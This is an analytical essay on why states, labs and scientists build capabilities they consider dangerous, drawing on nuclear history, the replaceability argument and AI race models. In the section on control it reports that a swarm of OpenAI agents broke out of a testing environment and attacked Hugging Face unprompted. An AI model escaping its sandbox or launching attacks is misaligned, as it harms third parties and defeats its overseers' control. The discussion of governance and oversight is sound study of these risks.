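# Why actors build capabilities they regard as dangerous, and what this does to dual-use governance

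## What does it mean to build something one regards as dangerous?

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay on the risks of the company's work. He wrote that no laboratory had solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The same day, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had made strong progress towards an automated AI researcher, due by March 2028, and admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself.

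Governments and scientists built things they regarded as dangerous before AI companies did. Governments built nuclear weapons that frightened the physicists who designed them, and virologists have made pathogens more transmissible to learn how to stop them. In each case the builder, meaning any state, laboratory, company or scientist that develops the capability, knew about the danger and often described it better than outsiders could. Umoh (2026) writes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the leaders of the AI companies fear a race they are trying to win. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that same month that companies must slow down their most powerful models, but the limits he proposed depend on the whole industry taking part.

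An actor can consistently build something it regards as dangerous, as long as it believes the world would be no better off if it abstained. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if it builds, and at 12 per cent if it leaves the field to less careful rivals. It can then warn everybody and carry on building, and be sincere in both. But nobody can observe the second figure, because the company's decision to build rules out the world it describes. The builder also supplies the estimate itself, and usually has a lot to gain from one that favours building.

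### Dual use and control

A dual-use capability is knowledge or technology that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Export-control officials still use it for anything with both a civilian and a military use. Other writers use it more broadly, for a technology with a good main purpose and a harmful secondary one that its developers did not intend. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), likewise starts from peaceful and legitimate research that somebody else may use to cause harm.

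That wider sense still excludes builders who want the weapon. A government that makes an atomic bomb intends its destructive power and claims that the benefit is deterring others. An account of why people build what they fear has to include that government, so the definition should not depend on what the builder intends.

Without some threshold, though, the definition covers nearly everything. WHO therefore singles out "dual-use research of concern", which people could easily misapply with little or no modification. Righetti and Boulanin draw a similar distinction in robotics. Someone could misuse an open-source surgical robot, but drone flight-control software is easier to misuse directly and can do harm on a larger scale.

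Even a good threshold does not separate a capability's harmful uses from its useful ones. An AI system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, and suppressing the ability across the board would hold back medicine and defensive research. Nuclear power has the same problem. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (1996) counted some 57 states that were operating or building reactors, and cited an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build a bomb in a crash programme. Technology can also move from military to civilian use. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes how drones that security forces try out in exceptional settings can become ordinary police equipment at home.

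Control is the ability to prevent accidents with a technology, its spread to others, its harmful use and, for AI, action against its operators' intent. These risks require different precautions, and a builder can be good at preventing one but very bad at preventing another.

A laboratory worker can cause harm without ill will by catching the virus she is studying and taking it home. WHO calls measures against such accidents "biosafety" and reserves "biosecurity" for protection against theft, misuse and deliberate release.

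A capability can begin to spread merely because others learn that it works. Sagan writes that the Soviet bomb programme gained new force after August 1945 because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that nuclear weapons were technically possible. Stalin reportedly told his scientists to deliver one as quickly as possible.

Righetti and Boulanin's example of harmful use is Islamic State, which for almost a decade has turned commercial drones and open-source software into weapons in the Middle East. The people who wrote that software had no part in the decision to use it in weapons.

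The last kind of failure is specific to AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a testing environment in the summer of 2026. The agents launched a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, although no one had stolen them or told them to attack.

Alignment is meant to prevent this by getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend and to act on acceptable values. A system can do the first without the second, as when it faithfully carries out a criminal's instructions. Harmful use and disobedience can also occur together, since an agent ordered to do damage may go further than its operator wanted.

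Alignment becomes harder to check under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. This is already partly under way. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work, though people still did nearly all the high-level planning, and more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a human to step in. Kahn writes that some researchers hope such systems will find better alignment methods, while many safety experts fear that their other abilities will grow faster.

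### The reasons builders give

Builders' explanations differ more in wording than in content. Most of them come down to one of these:

1. A rival will get there first. In the standard account of the Second World War programmes, which Sagan sets out, no major power was certain that an atomic bomb was possible, but each knew that others might be working on one. The replaceability argument, that building does no extra harm because someone else would build the thing anyway, is a close relative.
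2. Defence requires it. The strongest case Pachocki sees for quickly training much smarter models is the need for protection against other AI. Kahn finds the argument circular, because it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI.
3. The benefits outweigh the danger. In 2015 Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke of building artificial scientists to deal with disease, poverty and climate change, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).
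4. Only those at the front can influence the outcome. OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had first planned because, in Pachocki's telling, its leaders saw no other way to stay at the frontier and shape what advanced AI does to the world.
5. Curiosity, career or profit. Scientists in state weapons laboratories often favour an innovation, on one view that Sagan reports, simply because it is technically exciting and keeps money and prestige coming in.

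Builders seldom cite curiosity, career or profit in public, because these motives have no bearing on whether the world is better off if they build. The other reasons all concern what could happen if they abstain. A rival might build the capability anyway, a threat might go unanswered, the benefits might be lost, and the builders might lose the influence to improve the outcome.

### Telling a reason from a cause

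The reason a builder gives to justify the work may differ from its cause, meaning something without which the builder would not have done it. Sagan warns that the usual explanation of nuclear weapons, that states build them against foreign threats, rests largely on the word of decision-makers with a "vested interest" in showing that they served the nation. The other evidence for it is timing. Scholars start from a decision to build and work backwards to find a threat that "must" have produced it, and they can nearly always find one.

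Private letters and unguarded remarks are useful evidence because the speaker is not addressing voters, investors or a funding agency. At the Royal Society in London in 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said he expected political systems to use the technology to terrorise people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he then did the research. Hinton replied that he could give "the usual arguments", but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". A New Yorker reporter standing nearby wrote down the exchange. It shows that a builder may have the public reasons ready without thinking they are the real ones, though one remark at the end of a conference doesn't explain why he spent a career on the work.

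An actor's behaviour after its stated reason for building has gone is harder to fake than the statement. South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, told parliament in 1993 that his country had built its six atomic weapons against a Soviet threat in southern Africa. The government halted the programme in 1989, as the Cold War was ending, and destroyed the weapons in 1991. This timing is what one would expect if the threat had been the cause, but it does not prove that it was, and de Klerk's speech was itself a public justification.

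India's first nuclear test is easier to understand from how its government made decisions than from the threat it faced. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India. The threat from China explains why India would follow, but not why it took ten years. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a weapon, partly because of the estimated cost of 42 to 84 million dollars. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one. He promised a bomb in eighteen months and fifty bombs for under 21 million dollars, a figure that left out the reactors and separation plants. Shastri agreed to secret preparations for a "peaceful" explosion, but Bhabha's successor opposed any explosion and stopped them. After the successor died in 1971, the commission's scientists lobbied Indira Gandhi, by then prime minister, and India carried out the test in May 1974.

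Gandhi never explained why she decided to test a bomb. Sagan concludes that domestic politics explains the test better than the threat from China does, though he concedes that the evidence is not proof. The armed forces had no chance to say how a bomb would affect their war plans. The defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the test, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. No systematic weapons programme followed. Recession and riots had pushed support for the government to a record low, and support for Gandhi rose by a third in the month after the test.

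Farago (2025), in *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, replies that security considerations underlie such domestic struggles. The Indian case gives this some support, since the quarrel in New Delhi broke out over the Chinese test. But the government argued for a decade after that test, so the Chinese threat does not explain why it acted in 1974. China probably put the bomb on the agenda, and then scientists who wanted to build it and a prime minister in political trouble carried the project forward.

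Another test is how much a builder will give up for safety. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and the computing power it used for such training dropped sharply. This was a real sacrifice, though a company indifferent to safety might also have made it to protect its reputation. Then on 7 August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted where researchers could run it. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what this freed, so the total barely changed. The restriction may well have made Astra safer to work on, but as evidence that OpenAI will give up speed for safety, it is much weaker than the pause.

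### The instruments of governance

Regulators do not have to settle a builder's motives before limiting what it does. The main instruments for dual-use capabilities are these:

- Funding conditions: whoever pays for research sets terms. Since July 2026 the United States Government (2026) has refused to fund experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways, and a laboratory that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science money for up to five years.
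- Review boards: a panel examines a project before it starts. Under the same American policy an institution's own panel, with at least five members, assesses a borderline proposal, and an independent national body then makes a recommendation.
- Licensing: nobody may hold certain materials or run certain facilities without official permission. The Federal Select Agent Program does this for listed pathogens and toxins in the United States.
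- Export controls: a seller needs the state's permission to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad.
- Treaties: states bind themselves to one another. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on the security reading that Sagan describes, a state gives up the bomb on condition that its neighbours do too, and counts on some warning if one of them changes its mind.
- Voluntary commitments: builders publish limits for themselves, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Pachocki wants rules of this kind to become compulsory.

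Each governance instrument applies to only some builders. The American funding policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow it. It does not cover purely computational work, including software that designs new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign entity on the government's list of concern takes part. A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice.

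They also share a problem of timing, which David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Nuclear energy passed through the early stage quickly. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered how much energy atoms hold, dismissed the idea of extracting it as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the comment the next day, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the chain reaction. A treaty in 1932 would have imposed little burden, but no one could have explained why it was needed.

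Builders who sound the alarm early supply some of the missing knowledge, but this only partly eases the dilemma. They can usually describe the kind of harm but not when or how it would happen, and Pachocki himself calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. In biology, many researchers do not even recognise that their work could do harm, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026).

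Scholars disagree about how seriously to take the dilemma. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that it is a true dilemma, whereas *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the tension between knowledge and control goes deeper than Collingridge's version of it. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. For dangerous technologies, the assumption about power looks the weakest. Steering a technology early requires an authority over everyone who might build it, and where several states or companies are competing, there may be no such authority at any stage.

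Since nobody can foresee a technology's effects, Collingridge advised making choices that are easy to correct. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and watching for the point at which a technology becomes too entrenched to change. A builder who fears being overtaken has reason to do the reverse. Pachocki writes that from about 2017 OpenAI sought much more computing power and turned its research towards a few directions that would scale.

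## Is "someone else will build it anyway" a good reason?

The atomic bomb project of 1939–45 is one of the few cases where historians can check a builder's claim that a rival would have built the weapon anyway. Allied scientists began the work because they feared a German bomb, and Allied investigators later searched the German laboratories and learned what the Germans had been doing. The Allies continued their project after learning this, so historians can also judge how much fear of Germany still motivated it.

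### The race with Germany

In August 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein prepared a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. In the text reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Einstein called extremely powerful uranium bombs "conceivable" and thought that one carried by boat and exploded in a port might destroy the whole port. His evidence about Germany came in the last paragraph, where Einstein (1939) said he understood that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over. He added that the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American work on uranium. Both points suggested German interest in uranium, but neither showed that anyone was building a bomb.

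Seven months later, with even less evidence, two émigré physicists in Britain went further and urged that production of a bomb start at once. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, admitted that they had no information that other scientists had thought of such a weapon. But all the theoretical data were in print, so Germany might well be working on one, and it would be hard to find out because the plant need not be large enough to attract attention. They thought no shelter would give effective protection, so the best reply was the threat to use a similar bomb. Making one would take months at the very least, so it would be too late to begin once Germany had it. They wanted the bomb made even if Britain never meant to attack with it, and they doubted that Britain should, given the number of civilians who would die.

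This reasoning applies to any rival able to build a bomb, whether or not there is evidence of a German programme. Only proof that the rival was not building a bomb could refute it.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had the idea of an atomic bomb in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind. He feared that someone would build one, but "the thought that I would do it did not occur", he wrote in a passage quoted by The Independent. After Germany overran Poland, he began experiments in Liverpool. In *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he wanted a bomb so that nobody would use one. He believed that if Hitler had the bomb, only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it.

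American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to the historian Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015). That June Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory of what became the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about German work, but he assumed that German physicists were as good as his own and would have reached the same conclusion. The Germans were aware of the same possibilities, but around that time they decided that a bomb would take an immense effort that Germany could hardly spare, and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. Germany kept a modest research programme on reactors while the United States went into production.

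The Allies discovered their mistake gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project for the army, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this conclusion as final while there were definite reasons to question it. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few congressmen that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race to some of the same men in the past tense.

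The most direct evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found a trove of papers, according to HistoryNet. He concluded from documents, interviews, laboratory inspections and tests of river water that Germany had no bomb and would not get one soon. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the remaining scientists and materials. His doubts were reasonable, since failing to find a programme does not prove that there is none. But by that standard he could keep building the bomb until Germany surrendered, whatever his investigators found.

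### Why the work went on

Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, early in 1944. He saw the scale of the effort and realised that Germany could hardly be ahead, but he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then dying in their thousands as America's allies. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave.

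The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a dossier on Rotblat, which alleged that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. Rotblat used the dates in the dossier to show that the conversations it reported were invented. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Wellerstein writes that he was the only scientist who left, and notes that a biographer has found other factors in the decision besides the reason Rotblat himself gave.

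Many of those who stayed had also joined because of Germany. The reason Rotblat heard most often for staying was curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and would wait until after the test to debate using the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers. Rotblat considered all these people a minority with a social conscience, and thought the majority were content to let others decide what became of their work.

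This is one man's memory, forty years later, of colleagues he had disagreed with, but other accounts fit it. *The early days of Pugwash*, in Physics Today, attributes the continued work mainly to inertia, and also to the brutality of the war in the Far East. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist, had joined because he knew of no reason why the Germans could not do what the Americans could. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, he said in 1981 that he never thought to reconsider when Germany was defeated, and he called this immoral. South Africa halted its bomb programme as the Soviet threat receded, but the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's defeat. Fear of Germany therefore cannot explain why the project was completed, though it can explain why it began.

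Some scientists at the Chicago laboratory did think again in the summer of 1945. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) told the government that fear of a German bomb had been the compelling reason for building so fast. They urged it to demonstrate the weapon in a desert or on a barren island before considering its use on Japan. They expected the objection that taxpayers had paid for the bomb and would want a return, and answered that the country also held large stocks of poison gas it did not use. On 17 July, in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers wrote that Germany's defeat had "averted" the danger of atomic attack in that war. They asked the president not to use atomic bombs unless Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and had refused them.

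Neither group asked for work on the bomb to stop. Franck and his colleagues even suggested that if international control looked unlikely, the United States should put off any demonstration and use the time to lengthen its lead. A builder can keep using this justification indefinitely by changing the rival. By then Franck and his colleagues mainly had Russia in mind, as Groves had a year earlier.

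### The argument in premises

The replaceability argument received its best-known philosophical treatment in 1975, in Jonathan Glover's essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the essay's Polish translation, starts from a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not. With the conditions that this leaves unspoken, the argument is:

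1. If one abstains, a rival will build the capability.
2. The rival will finish about as soon.
3. The capability will be at least as dangerous in the rival's hands.
4. One's own entry changes none of this.
5. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.

The argument is that building a dangerous capability is not wrong if someone else will build it anyway. Glover says a hired killer or a police torturer could offer the same excuse, and most people would not take it seriously from them. But he thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find the argument very hard to answer.

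One familiar answer to "someone else will build it anyway" is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Glover thinks this answer fails, for a reason he takes from the philosopher David Lyons. A full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if they all refused. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description avoids this problem, but can give disastrous advice. A state in a nuclear stand-off might conclude that it should disarm because the world would be better if all states did, then disarm alone and be destroyed.

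Glover has more hope for arguments from side effects, which deny that taking the job changes nothing. If the scientist refuses, he could do useful research instead, while his replacement might not have done any otherwise. If he accepts, the work becomes somewhat more respectable to colleagues who value his opinion. Refusing on principle may also slightly change moral attitudes in science. He could take the job and campaign against the work, but he would look like a hypocrite.

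Rotblat's case fits this account closely. His departure probably did nothing to slow the bomb. He turned to the medical uses of nuclear physics and later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from many countries met to discuss the nuclear threat. But because he was ordered to keep silent, colleagues who shared his doubts never heard why he had left, and his departure lost the side effect that might have mattered most in 1944.

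Side effects can also favour taking the job. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and no prospect of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. If the balance then favours taking it, anyone who objects must challenge the premise that only outcomes matter. The philosopher Bernard Williams did so by imagining a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if he shoots one himself. Williams argued that it is not obvious the traveller should accept, because what a person does matters morally as well as what happens. He did not claim that the traveller must refuse. On this view, a physicist may decline to make a bomb that others will make regardless.

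Glover replies that someone who refuses in such a case keeps his hands clean while other people suffer the harm. He adds that strong guilt can be mistaken, as when an atheist feels guilty for missing church, and that one can admire a refusal and still think it the wrong choice. These points are fair against a refusal that leads to nineteen deaths, but weaker against Rotblat's, which harmed nobody as far as anyone knows.

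Building a capability because someone else would build it anyway may also be unfair. Glover compares a man who leaves others to push a car with one who leaves others to vote, and objects only to the first, because the others then have to push harder. *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of Pomona College class notes, replies that unfairness can be bad even when it burdens nobody. If so, a laboratory that builds while others hold back may wrong them even if its work makes no difference to the danger.

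The claim that someone else will build it anyway is far more plausible for a single employee than for a government. The Manhattan Project could replace one physicist, but no other country could have taken the place of the United States, which was the only one putting the necessary industrial effort into a bomb. A scientist may therefore be right that the project will go on without him, even if its leaders are wrong that the bomb will be built without the project.

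### What building does to the total risk

Builders often make a stronger claim than Glover's scientist: that the world is safer if they build, because they will be more careful. Whether this is true depends on how likely a rival is to build and how risky each version would be. Suppose that if the builder abstains, a rival builds with probability 0.6, and that the rival's version carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, while the builder's own would carry 10 per cent.

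| Choice | What the rival does | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstain | Builds with probability 0.6 | 0.6 × 20% = 12% |
| Build | Gives up | 10% |
| Build | Races, and both sides cut corners | 15% |
| Build | Carries on exactly as before | 1 − (0.9 × 0.88) = 20.8% |

Building looks two percentage points better than abstaining if the rival gives up, but it is three points worse if entry starts a race that raises the total risk to 15 per cent. The last row, which assumes that the two risks are independent, shows an easily overlooked case in which a careful builder increases the danger by adding a second programme without displacing the first.

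The comparison is sensitive to guesses. At a total risk of 10 per cent, building is safer than abstaining only if the rival's chance of building is above one half, and at 15 per cent only if it is above three quarters. If a builder's entry has a probability *q* of starting a race, and the rival otherwise gives up, the expected risk of building is 10 + 5*q* per cent, which exceeds 12 per cent once *q* is above 0.4. Few people could tell whether such a probability is 0.3 or 0.5. In June 1942, Compton would presumably have put the chance of a German bomb well above 0.6, though he had no information from Germany.

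The calculation treats every catastrophe as equally bad, but the physicists of 1940 thought a bomb in Hitler's hands far worse than one in Roosevelt's. It also ignores time. If the rival would need ten more years, abstaining leaves ten years in which to negotiate controls. Franck and his colleagues valued delay for a similar reason, even in a race they could not prevent. They wanted other nations to enter it reluctantly, without definite knowledge that the "thing does work".

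### Creating the rival one fears

Expecting a rival to build a weapon can cause the rival to build it. Suppose one government suspects another of building a weapon and starts its own programme. The other finds out and starts one in response, which confirms the first government's suspicion. If each government would build only because it expects the other to, both building and both abstaining are stable outcomes, and in either case each government's expectation turns out to be correct.

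The same figures show how this misleads a builder. Suppose the rival's chance of building is 0.3 if the builder abstains and 0.9 once the builder has entered. Abstaining would have meant a risk of 0.3 × 20 = 6 per cent. But a builder who estimates the rival's chance only after entering sees a rival that is almost certain to build, calculates the risk of abstaining as 0.9 × 20 = 18 per cent, and concludes that even a race at 15 per cent was safer.

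The Allies believed Germany was working on an atomic bomb and built their own, but the German physicists did not believe the Allies had one. After Germany surrendered, the British held a group of these physicists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. The extracts in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) show them refusing to believe the news of Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent of them, suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. Frisch and Peierls had asked for secrecy in 1940 so that no rumour would set a German scientist thinking about a bomb. Because the secret held, what Germany did is a fair guide to what it would have done if the Allies had not pursued a bomb, though the bombing of German industry complicates the comparison. Germany would very probably still not have built one during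 the war.

The Soviet Union did respond. Franck and his colleagues had predicted that without an international agreement the race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. They also warned that unannounced use of the bomb might make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany". Those nations would then reason about America as American scientists had reasoned about Hitler. The army's censors blacked out the warning, but Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, later managed to read it, though he is not quite certain of the word "nascent".

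The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. The American project gave the Soviet government proof that a bomb would work, a reason to hurry and some of the designs. But a Soviet programme already existed in 1945, and the Franck Report said that Russian scientists had understood the basic facts by 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. The Soviets might well have built a bomb without the American project, but it is unlikely that they would have done so by 1949.

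### The case for starting

The scientists who pressed for a bomb in 1939 and 1940 were wrong about Germany, but they had good reason to worry. Scientists in Germany had been the first to split uranium, in 1938, and many physicists thought the country might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum. Wellerstein, who criticizes the later claims, considers the fears up to 1942 arguably justified because the United States and Germany were then in similar positions.

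The possible mistakes were also very unequal. If the Allies built a bomb they turned out not to need, they would have wasted a great deal of money and brought a terrible weapon into the world sooner, but if they abstained and Germany built one, Hitler might have won the war. Even a 10 per cent chance of a German bomb could therefore justify starting work on a deterrent. The chemist Seaborg, who signed the Franck Report, later defended the decision to build against young people who called it a mistake, saying they had not lived through the time when "we thought we were losing the race with Adolf Hitler". Einstein came to regret the letter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes him as saying he would never have lifted a finger "had I known" that Germany would fail, but he could not have known that in 1939.

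This defence applies to a bomb built to deter Germany. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research and later supported using the bomb on Japan, told Roosevelt in 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if the target were Japan, which had no such weapon. The defence also has no built-in limit. Wellerstein writes that Groves found even a very late German bomb so unacceptable that the possibility of one could justify nearly anything. The only way to check such reasoning is to take the dangers of building as seriously as those of not building. Frisch and Peierls considered the civilians a British bomb would kill, but not a postwar arms race. By 1944 Niels Bohr was discussing that prospect with Rotblat at Los Alamos.

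The belief that Germany might build an atomic bomb first was reasonable in 1939, but it needed checking as the work grew. In a June 1942 memo, Compton asked for better intelligence about Germany as well as a faster American programme. The programme moved into production that year, but Groves did not appoint a dedicated group to investigate the German effort until late 1943.

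## How does competition change the risk that builders accept?

Precautions take time, and a rival that skips them may finish first, so competition can lead every builder, even one that meant to be careful, to accept more risk than it would alone. Late in 2025 Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. On average, the experts gave competitive racing a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses. These are opinions about events with no track record, so the exact figure means little. Most of the more detailed work on how racing raises risk is theoretical.

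### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds first. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. If the winner chose *s* = 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

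Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the most capable team leads the next best by Δ. The leader can afford to be more careful than its rival, but if it is too careful the rival can overtake by cutting its own precautions. How much safety the leader can afford depends on which of these the rival prefers:

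- Letting the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the rival values that success at 1 − *e*, so the rival expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- Overtaking. The rival has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so it expects almost *s* − Δ.

The rival has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

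If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, it chooses *s* = 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The rival's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. At *s* = 0.6, the rival would expect 0.3 from losing and 0.4 from overtaking, so it would cut its precautions to win. If *e* = 1, the leader has to lower *s* to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The leader fears disaster as much as before, but it takes more risk because its rival will now take more risk to avoid losing.

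Both teams might gain from a deal. With *e* = 0.5, the leader could choose complete safety if the rival promised never to overtake. The leader's expected payoff would then rise from 0.4 to 1, and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the rival could expect 0.8 by breaking its promise. With *e* = 1, the rival would not want the deal, because it gains nothing from the leader's success, however safe the leader is.

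### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk when teams know less. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. The table uses their formulas with µ = 1, which means the weakest possible team could just match the strongest if it dropped every precaution and the strongest kept them all.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
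| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster in every row. When all capabilities are known, this happens because adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the best two. The average lead falls from a third to a sixth, which leaves the leader less room for precautions.

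Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, because each then chooses a safety level without knowing whether the race is close. A leader that knows its rival is just behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. This doesn't make secrecy a good policy in general, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

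Adding teams can also make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These percentages assume that full precautions remove all danger and that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they aren't forecasts. The direction of each effect is more useful than its size, and the directions suggest reducing enmity, merging teams and favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners saves little time. In practice, builders act on the lead they think they have, as when the Manhattan Project hurried to beat a German bomb programme that barely existed.

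### Could the builders stop?

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, and some team always builds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) criticises the model as static because it leaves out what builders can observe of one another and how they might coordinate over time. Real builders can slow down or stop, and they can watch whether others do the same.

Holding back may be attractive because a disaster would hit the winner too. Suppose two firms each value winning alone at 100, sharing the lead at 50, and either defeat or disaster at 0. If both hold back, they get 50 each. If either races, disaster occurs with probability *d*. The expected payoff is then 100(1 − *d*) for a firm that races alone, or 50(1 − *d*) for each firm if both race.

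When *d* is below one half, each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *d* is above one half, a firm does better by holding back if its rival also holds back. At *d* = 0.6, for example, racing alone is worth 40 and holding back together is worth 50. But if the rival races, racing is still better than losing, so there are two stable outcomes, one where both firms race and one where both hold back.

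*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result in a fuller model, where two firms choose their speed at every moment and risk disaster whenever capability runs ahead of safety. If the hazard is low, tied firms cannot sustain a permanent pause. At intermediate levels of hazard, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. Faster progress in safety research also favours pacing. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* is therefore right to question the usual picture, at least for builders who think the danger is high, since they race because they expect others to.

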